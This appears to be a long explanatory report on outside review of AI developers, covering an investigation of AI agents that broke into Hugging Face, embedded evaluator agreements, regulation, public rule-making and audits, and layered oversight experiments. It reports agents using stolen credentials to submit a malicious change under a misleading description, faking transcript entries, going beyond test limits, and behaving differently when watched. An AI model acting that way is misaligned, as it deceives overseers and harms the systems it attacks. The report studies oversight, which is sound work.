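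The reviewers therefore had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. The reviewers found no case of an analyst lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed one.

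The review was partly self-critique, since copies of one model were judging the conduct of other copies. This arrangement carries a particular risk of correlated errors, and adding a second copy as a check did little to reduce that risk. The reviewers believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

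Even so, the review added to the public record by quantifying the scale of the incident. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. It also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all apparently small trials, which matters to anyone who relies on such records. OpenAI drew on the review in its own report. The reviewers did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their review.

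OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let the reviewers publish 30 of these verbatim, and they paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. The reviewers also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

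Wijk and colleagues openly explain why they were accommodating. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this worry affected their judgement calls during editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment removed one source of pressure, but the reviewers still needed OpenAI's cooperation and hoped that it and other companies would cooperate again.

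A commenter on the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI, not the reviewers, for these terms. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents if companies will not agree to it voluntarily.

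### The pledge to embed evaluators

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much closer access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to pace AI development, beginning with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

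The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that much of the risk now arises before release. Evaluators have mostly tested finished models through an external connection, but GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that the danger also depends on how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, and most of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test of released products would not have covered that model. Embedding also lets evaluators examine sensitive material under the company's own security controls.

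GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that evaluators assess continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate concerns. It recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

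The White House then took up part of the idea. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI later cited it as a reason for admitting assessors.

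### A dispute over talking to evaluators

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's reviewers.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes Korbak's account of his firing. He wrote that a manager said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said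 the dismissals sent remaining staff the message that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. In a statement on X reported by KJZZ, OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' letter to its safety leadership.

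Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. The dismissals matter for outside review even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because evaluators learn what to ask for partly from employees. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired have a reason to avoid evaluators. The three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but the researchers are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now tell outsiders less.

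### The November agreements

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees they can talk to |
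| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

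The agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of them seem free to talk to employees. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

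METR had said only a month earlier that evaluators should ideally have access to a company's code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, a view quoted in Mother Jones. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assignment is narrower than the survey of misconduct METR had proposed. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, he said he had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

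Some restrictions weaken the features that make embedding worthwhile. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. If it found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on an unreleased one, the public would see only the favourable results. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's warning is most useful when the company disputes it, but that is also when OpenAI may be least inclined to confirm it.

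The assessors did win some protection. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Transluce will list the access it requested and the requests OpenAI declined. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and workspace, and approves the individual staff members.

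The four vary in independence. Apollo has previously worked with OpenAI to test methods for making OpenAI's models behave. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but it may now examine models trained with methods it helped to test. Goodfire's assignment looks more like technical help for OpenAI than institutional review, because its main audience is the company's own researchers. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

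The assignments also leave gaps in subject matter. Three deal mainly with alignment or the tests for it, and Apollo's also covers monitoring. None focuses on the security controls and permissions that GovAI lists, although agents that obtained permissions they should not have had were central to the July incident. thezvi also points out that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

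### What the law can compel

Laws could fill some of these gaps, but they differ in what they let an authority demand. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it follows California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

The California law mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. The law gives outside evaluators no right to enter a company or examine its models. Regulators who rely on it see what the developer has written down. This helps them catch broken promises but is much less useful for finding flaws the developer missed.

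The EU's code is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can include the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The certified bodies that hear disputes about social media have no comparable sanction against a platform that sends them nothing.

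American states can also put pressure on OpenAI. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that state attorneys general obtained commitments about safety and security decisions when OpenAI restructured, and that its nonprofit parent kept full control of those decisions. The group argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for how OpenAI tested and supervised the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

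A lawsuit can cover much more than METR's review, which examined one incident in less than three weeks and excluded remedies. Courts can order a company to produce documents and change its conduct. But they act after the harm and often take years, and a company preparing its defence has reason to say as little as possible. The US government acted faster in June 2026, when its restriction on foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but such an order changes who can use a model and does not fix the model itself.

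### Evaluations and later behaviour

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. About two weeks later, copies of the same model were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR had set out to measure the model's ability, specifically how long a software task it could complete. Most of the attackers came from another model that METR had not evaluated, and OpenAI had switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the hacking test. It would therefore be unfair to call the evaluation a failed prediction. But someone who had read only that measurement would have had little idea of how the model would behave alongside hundreds of other agents, with an impossible task and days to work on it.

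METR found that the measurement depended heavily on METR's own analytical choices, which made it less reliable. Even a precise test can mislead if models behave differently when they know that someone is watching. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI as evidence that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. This is a good reason to let evaluators read records of ordinary internal use, where a model has less cause to think it is being tested. Apollo's new assignment includes such records.

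Testing can also cause harm. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to how the tests and their controls were configured, combined with the models' growing abilities. Evaluators often ask for versions with weaker safeguards so that they can measure the model's abilities rather than the safeguards. They then need containment as strong as the developer's, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that even that may not be enough.

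More staff time would help with some of these problems. METR's review took three people six days, or 18 working days. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days, enough to read far more of the evidence themselves. But extra time will not give them access to records that OpenAI withholds, and they will still have to use AI to search the rest. Greenblatt said after the August review that there were no good methods yet for understanding what large groups of AI agents are doing.

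Even a well-staffed review does not guarantee that a company will fix the flaws reviewers find. The August reviewers had no authority to require changes and no mandate to check later whether OpenAI had made any. Transluce can complain to executives and to the board's committee, but its published terms do not let it delay a release. The committee will receive the full findings and is better placed to act on them.

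### The case for voluntary review

METR's August report is evidence that voluntary review can be worth having. OpenAI gave the reviewers access less than three weeks after the attack, while its own investigation was still going on. It shared more than a thousand transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning and which it attested were unredacted. It also let the reviewers run its models ten times as fast and turned off restrictions that were blocking their analysis. Researchers took time to answer their questions in a busy period. Wijk and colleagues call this an "excellent precedent". They had reasons to be polite, but the data they obtained supports their assessment.

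Legal requirements do not reliably produce that kind of help. The European platforms that gave dispute bodies no evidence were legally required to engage with them in good faith. A regulator with stronger powers might get the files but still struggle to interpret them without engineers willing to explain them. Voluntary review can also start immediately, before legislators agree on definitions, and what reviewers learn about access and security could make later rules more practical.

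Voluntary review is weak because the company can withdraw or narrow it just when outsiders most need it. Between September and November, OpenAI went from promising employee-like access to offering several limited pilots, without breaking any law. It might be sensible to leave the daily work to voluntary cooperation but give a regulator the power to step in when a company refuses access or disregards a serious finding. The Commission's powers could fill that role in Europe. In the United States, Transluce's promised list of declined requests may be the first public evidence of how often a regulator would need such a power.

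## Public input and flaw reports from outside the developer

Evaluators and regulators examine AI on the public's behalf, but members of the public can also take part directly. Some developers have produced rules for a model by asking a sample of people how it should behave. Other projects produce critiques by looking for what AI products do wrong, sometimes with help from ordinary users. People call both public review. The rules also help critics, because it is easier to object to a one-sided answer if the developer has promised balanced ones.

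### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an early experiment in writing rules with the public. They recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They could not match it by race because the recruitment company did not track it. They also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

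Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on the constitution that Anthropic already used to train its Claude models. After voting on 30 statements, a participant could propose new ones. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

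To choose among these, they sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement as

P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

where each term is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. Suppose that group A has 70% of the participants and 95% of them agree with a statement, but only 40% of group B do. Overall, 78.5% of participants agree, yet the score is only 0.38. The researchers accepted statements that scored at least 0.723, a threshold that gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

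*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both. If 10% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the statement passes. To block a statement, a minority spread evenly across the two groups would need to be about 15% of participants. In this case the majority did look after at least one minority, since the public constitution included a request that the model be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically address.

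The researchers trained one model on each constitution, using Anthropic's Constitutional AI method and keeping everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and more often described good behaviour than bad. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

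The model trained on the public's rules reflected Americans' political opinions less closely than the other model, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that followed their rules would not necessarily share their views.

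The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, so participants could not learn from this experiment whether it followed a rule they had voted for. The researchers compared replies to selected questions. In one example, the public model explained why scientists accept the moon landing, while the other model refused to answer. This fits the public constitution's emphasis on evidence, but the researchers had written some of the questions to bring out differences. *C3AI* (2025) noted a year later that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

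### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI had already written its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, when it sought public input for *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All had to read English. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. OpenAI selected the requests and generated the replies.

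To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec's text. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. They differed most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec, because the model was trained on human preference data, and its rankings might match people's partly for that reason, even where the Spec is vague.

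OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought the ranking model's choices closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed something the automated method missed, that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

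Company reviewers then accepted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected some as impractical or contrary to OpenAI's principles. They were less willing to change the rules with the most authority over users and developers. They also weighed risks that participants had no reason to consider when judging one reply at a time, such as large-scale political manipulation. This concern was reasonable, but OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, who might have disagreed with its reading of their answers or accepted the risk.

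In January 2026, OpenAI returned to the same data and published the roughly 15,000 criteria that participants had used to judge replies to 986 requests (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). In a new round, 982 people, including 685 from the original survey, ranked replies to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's preferences better, matching its average ranking in about 75% of comparisons.

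The scoring favours criteria that OpenAI supplied. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each request and could add their own, but nobody else saw these additions. In the full version of the scores, a criterion's weight grows with the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a ready-made criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as an equally strong one written by a single participant.

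The shorter version, which keeps up to four criteria per request that are meant to be compatible, can hide disagreement. In one request, a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under one criterion, the model should not express personal opinions, but under another it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Presumably some participants wanted the first and others the second. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

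Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026). Public feedback is one of several sources of proposals. OpenAI also released a set of tests that check whether its models follow the Spec, which the earlier Anthropic experiment lacked. Outsiders can use these tests to point to a specific rule that a model breaks, but OpenAI still decides what the rule should be.

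### Audits by users and for users

Surveys can miss faults that appear only when people use a product. In a user-led audit, ordinary users look for such faults and help decide which ones matter. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *AISPA* that WeAudit, a 2025 project, helps users at each stage of an audit to raise problems they have experienced. Users may notice problems that a company's testers would miss, such as a chatbot mishandling their dialect or misunderstanding their religion.

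AISPA is an audit by specialists on behalf of users. It examines system prompts, the standing instructions that companies rarely show to users. The researchers collected the system prompts of 88 commercial products from public repositories of leaked or published prompts. They looked for instructions that protect users or work against them in eight areas, such as privacy, truthfulness and manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels, trained annotators checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed, which reduces false alarms but probably increases misses.

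Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction. One told the model never to say it was an AI. Another told it to use personal information in its answers without revealing that it had. All but one of the products had protective instructions, often in the same prompt as problematic ones. Only 21 had them in all eight areas.

Lin and colleagues report that prompts became more protective between 2024 and 2025, with the average number of protective instructions rising from 15.0 to 38.4. But the average prompt also grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per 1,000 characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3. Counting instructions also favors companies that write protections into the prompt over those that train them into the model. The audit did not test how the products behaved.

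Anthropic had the most protective instructions per product and almost no problematic ones. However, Anthropic's own model proposed the labels, and Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to similar models. Human annotators could reject the model's proposals and add instructions it had missed, but the audit would still be worth repeating with another company's model.

### From a flaw report to a fix

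Software companies often handle security flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Many also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. The company decides which flaws a bounty covers, so it might pay for a report of a way to steal data but not for evidence that a chatbot flatters its users. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI developers adopt coordinated disclosure, with legal protection for researchers who report flaws. Without such protection, a company could treat the research as a breach of its terms of use. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that online platforms have sometimes blocked outside researchers.

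Flaws in a model's answers can be harder to report than ordinary software bugs, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model answers a question wrongly 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A useful report therefore gives the exact wording of the question, the version of the model, and how many attempts failed.

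A user might notice that the chatbot avoids saying whether it is an AI, but cannot see the instruction never to admit to being one. The AISPA researchers could quote that instruction and explain what was wrong with it only because the system prompt had reached a public repository. The company would have no difficulty finding the sentence they quoted, but it is free to ignore them. If it says it has removed the sentence, outsiders can check only if it publishes the new prompt or someone leaks it.

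The cases that Cohen and Suzor collect suggest that many reports get no further than the company, though nobody seems to have counted where most of them stop. Company procedures usually deal with one person's complaint at a time. Advocacy groups often need a personal contact or a public scandal to get a response, and companies pay more attention to groups that bring in revenue.

Full Fact had more success when it published corrections, and some assistants began giving the right answer within days. An assistant that searches the web can pick up a corrected fact from a news article, but the article cannot change the assistant's system prompt or training. Faults in a whole system may need pressure from several sources. In Australia's robodebt scheme, the government used an automated calculation to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often wrongly. Complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower,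 press reports, lawsuits and official inquiries all helped expose it.

### Orderly deliberation or open opposition

People who want more public influence over AI disagree about how to get it. Some favour an organised process in which a representative group considers the options and looks for common ground. Huang, Liao and colleagues argue that people may accept rules they disagree with if the procedure was fair. They say their own process gave every participant an equal chance to propose and vote. Supporters of deliberation also expect people to look beyond their own interests when they have to give reasons and hear other people's.

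Cohen and Suzor think such processes need organised opposition alongside them. A company that runs a consultation can leave out awkward questions, ignore the answers and still claim public support. Even a sincere search for consensus can hide the objections of people who lost the argument or were never invited. Cohen and Suzor want groups to be able to challenge a company's decisions at any time. For this, they say, groups need formal ways to act together, power over AI must be divided among bodies that can check one another, and outsiders need information that the company does not control.

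| Case | Who chose the questions | Who could refuse the result | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, after the researchers' examples and moderation | The researchers and Anthropic | American adults who had heard of generative AI |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | English readers in 19 countries |
| AISPA | The researchers | Each company whose product they audited | A model, trained annotators and three experts |

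The Anthropic experiment gave participants the most control over the agenda, though the researchers still set its limits. For example, they removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity because their model could not do so. Many AI agents can now send email, so the statement would be relevant today, and the public and the developer might disagree about it.

Neither company's sample closely resembled the people its models affect. Claude and ChatGPT have users around the world, many of whom do not read English. Excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI also leaves out some who are affected by it without knowing, such as a patient whose insurer uses it to assess claims. Any sample of 1,000 will also contain few members of a small minority, even though they may be the only people to experience a particular harm. Open complaint channels are better suited to finding such harms,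 because one well-documented case can be enough to reveal them.

Opposition can also be unrepresentative, because groups with money, time and experience can dominate it. Some people will use it in bad faith. In 2016 loosely organised users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into misbehaving. Cohen and Suzor reply that people also organise to influence consultations, where their coordination is harder to see. They suggest objective criteria for deciding which groups can bring a formal challenge. That would make manipulation easier to detect, but poorer groups would still need funding to compete.

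These cases are a weak test of deliberation because participants in the Anthropic experiment voted on one another's statements without a structured discussion, and those in OpenAI's survey worked alone. A citizens' assembly that heard experts and debated for several weekends might reach better-considered conclusions, for instance about political content. It would still have little power if the company could reject its conclusions, which is the main weakness Cohen and Suzor identify.

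### What a standing board can bind a company to do

Meta's Oversight Board partly removes that weakness, because its rulings on individual posts bind the company, though its policy recommendations do not. For AI, power over policy would matter more, because a constitution or the Model Spec, like a platform's content policy, affects a vast number of later cases. A board with the same powers over OpenAI could advise the company to change the Spec but could not require it to.

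To do more, a board would need binding authority over at least some rules, such as the power to suspend a new rule until the company answered its objections. That would slow the company down, and the board could make mistakes too, so it would have to explain its decisions. In 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman without giving clear reasons. Cohen and Suzor argue that this made the decision look arbitrary to outsiders, and pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back.

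A board also needs protection from the company it oversees. Google dissolved an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner. Most members of an ethics board at Axon, the taser maker, resigned after the company failed to consult them about plans for taser-equipped drones in schools. Cohen and Suzor suggest that the law could require companies to have certain oversight posts, or that independent committees could make the appointments. Meta's board, which the company funds and partly chose, has neither safeguard in full.

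## Tests and cases of layers working together

No known trial has tested all three layers together. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that combined AI critics with human approval, a conference that added AI reviews to human ones, and a very small study in which people and a model checked each other's reviews. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, outside checks found the fault, but the scheme carried on for years.

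### AI research with human approval

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out whole social science projects, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. Both versions of their system included self-critique, with copies of the model criticising the research design and reviewing the draft. In the constrained version, fixed program code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a human lead researcher had to approve the question, the design and publication. In the unconstrained version, the model wrote its own code for the data and statistics, and the project moved between stages without anyone's approval.

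The main experiment had 200 projects, 25 for each version on each of four datasets. Three experts judged each project by majority vote, without knowing which version had produced it.

| Share of projects | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| The data could not answer the question | 17% | 63% |
| The design could not support a claim about cause and effect | 35% | 69% |
| The text did not match the results or sources | 22% | 71% |
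| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

The unconstrained version failed in 72% of projects even though it had AI critics. An invented reference or other fabrication was the main fault in 21 of those 72 failures and in three of the 16 failures in the constrained version. The gap between the versions was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate was 88% without the constraints and 16% with them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that human approval helps most with material unlike a model's training data, but 25 projects per group are too few to establish differences between datasets.

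The lead researcher approved projects from inside the team, and the experts only scored the results. The experiment therefore had no institutional review in the sense used here, and no user challenge.

### Counting a stopped project as a success

In the constrained version, 35 of the 100 projects had an unsound design, but only 16 counted as failures, because Zhu and colleagues counted a flawed project as a failure only if it went forward. If the lead researcher refused to approve it, they counted the refusal as a success. At least 19 flawed projects must therefore have been stopped, but the total number of refusals is unpublished.

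This is a reasonable way to measure containment, since a paper that is never published can't mislead anyone. But a researcher who refused every project would have a failure rate of zero, because refusing a sound project doesn't count as a failure.

Other ways of counting give less impressive results. If every unsound design counts, whether or not the researcher stopped it, the constraints roughly halve the rate, from 69% to 35%. Among approved papers, the only ones some readers see, the flawed share would be 20% with 19 refusals (16 of the remaining 81 papers) and 27% with 40 refusals.

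To be usable, a project would need to meet all three criteria. In the unconstrained version, 28 of 100 did. In the constrained version, the number could be anywhere from 26 to 65, because the published figures don't show how often different faults occurred in the same project. Faults overlapped almost completely in the unconstrained version, so the number for the constrained version is probably closer to 65. The constraints probably produced more sound research, but how much more is unclear.

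The refusals also weaken the blinding. A record that ended with a person declining to publish could only have come from the constrained version, so the experts could have recognised it.

A separate test of 80 projects on two of the datasets tried fixed code and human approval individually. Each figure is the failure rate among 20 projects, again counting refusals as successes.

| | Human approval | No human approval |
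|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Approval and fixed code each seem to help less when the other is in place. Approval reduced failures by 15 points with fixed code and by 25 without it. If the two measures reinforced each other, approval would have helped more with fixed code. Zhu and colleagues do see a sign of reinforcement, because removing both measures raised the failure rate by 50 points, more than the 15 and 25 points from removing each alone.

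The results are close to what independent layers would produce. Approval alone reduced the failure rate from 70% to 45%, and fixed code alone halved it to 35%. If the two layers worked independently, 22.5% of projects would fail with both in place, and 20% did. But with only 20 projects per group, chance could have produced this pattern. Even the benefit of approval is uncertain in this smaller test, since 13 of 40 projects failed with it and 21 of 40 without it.

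One project shows how the parts can work together. The model proposed comparing rural and urban residents to measure whether a new health insurance scheme in rural China had affected inflammation. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. The fixed code tested that assumption and showed that the groups had already been diverging before the scheme began. The AI critics at first understated the problem and treated narrower samples as possible solutions, but later rounds of review gave it more weight. The code's evidence was hard to dismiss, and the lead researcher acted on it by refusing to approve the paper.

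### AI reviews at a scientific conference

The AI conference AAAI-26 tried AI criticism on a much larger scale in 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in its main review process received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine each paper in five stages, draft a review, criticise the draft for unsupported claims and revise it. Another model then screened the finished reviews, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The AI reviews did not give scores or replace any human reviewers. They cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating the use of its models.

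The arrangement roughly matched each layer, since the model criticised its own review, authors could reply to it, and senior committee members made the decision. But the committee was judging papers, not overseeing the AI. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first round received the AI review with the rejection, so they could not reply before the decision. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved decisions.

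The conference measured opinions of the reviews with a survey. Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, and rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points, was on whether the review accurately identified technical errors. Respondents also thought AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and put too much weight on minor issues. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

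These comparisons have two weaknesses besides relying on voluntary responses. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall gaps may partly reflect who answered. The gaps were also larger among authors, who have a stake in what a review says about their paper. Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

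To test accuracy, Biswas and colleagues had one model plant 783 errors in published papers and another judge whether the reviews found them. The full system found 64% of the errors, while a model given the same task in a single instruction found 43%. The system did best on faulty calculations and proofs (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The staged process therefore improved detection, but the test doesn't show whether the AI was more accurate than human reviewers, because no person took it and the results include no false alarm rate.

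In the test, the system also lost some correct criticisms while combining and revising its findings. The stage that looked for errors about significance found 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%. An extra step can therefore remove real findings as well as false ones, and an operator who tests only the final output will not know where the real ones were lost.

In a narrow but reassuring check of the live reviews, the researchers found only one faulty citation out of 1,356 in 100 reviews. It named a real paper but the wrong venue.

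### People and a model checking each other

At AAAI-26, the reviewers could consult the AI review alongside the paper. In the small trial described earlier from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four people who had the same AI critique gave a paper very similar ratings. The researchers suspect that the critique anchored them, pulling their judgements towards a common starting point.

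The four participants could also read the paper, but two did not. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their work. The one who thought it made the work worse had read the paper and worried that the critique might be biased. The original reviewers had also seen the authors' reply before settling on their ratings, so anchoring may not be the only reason the two groups' ratings differed. But if people find it easier to judge a critique than a paper, some will stop reading the paper, and they cannot notice what the critique left out.

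In the trial, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1 also read the four original human reviews without their ratings and inferred the rating each text implied. For one review it inferred 6 out of 10 where the reviewer had given 3, and for another, 8 where the reviewer had given 6. Such a mismatch could alert a chair to a harsh score that the review's text doesn't support, but it could equally mean that the model rates too generously.

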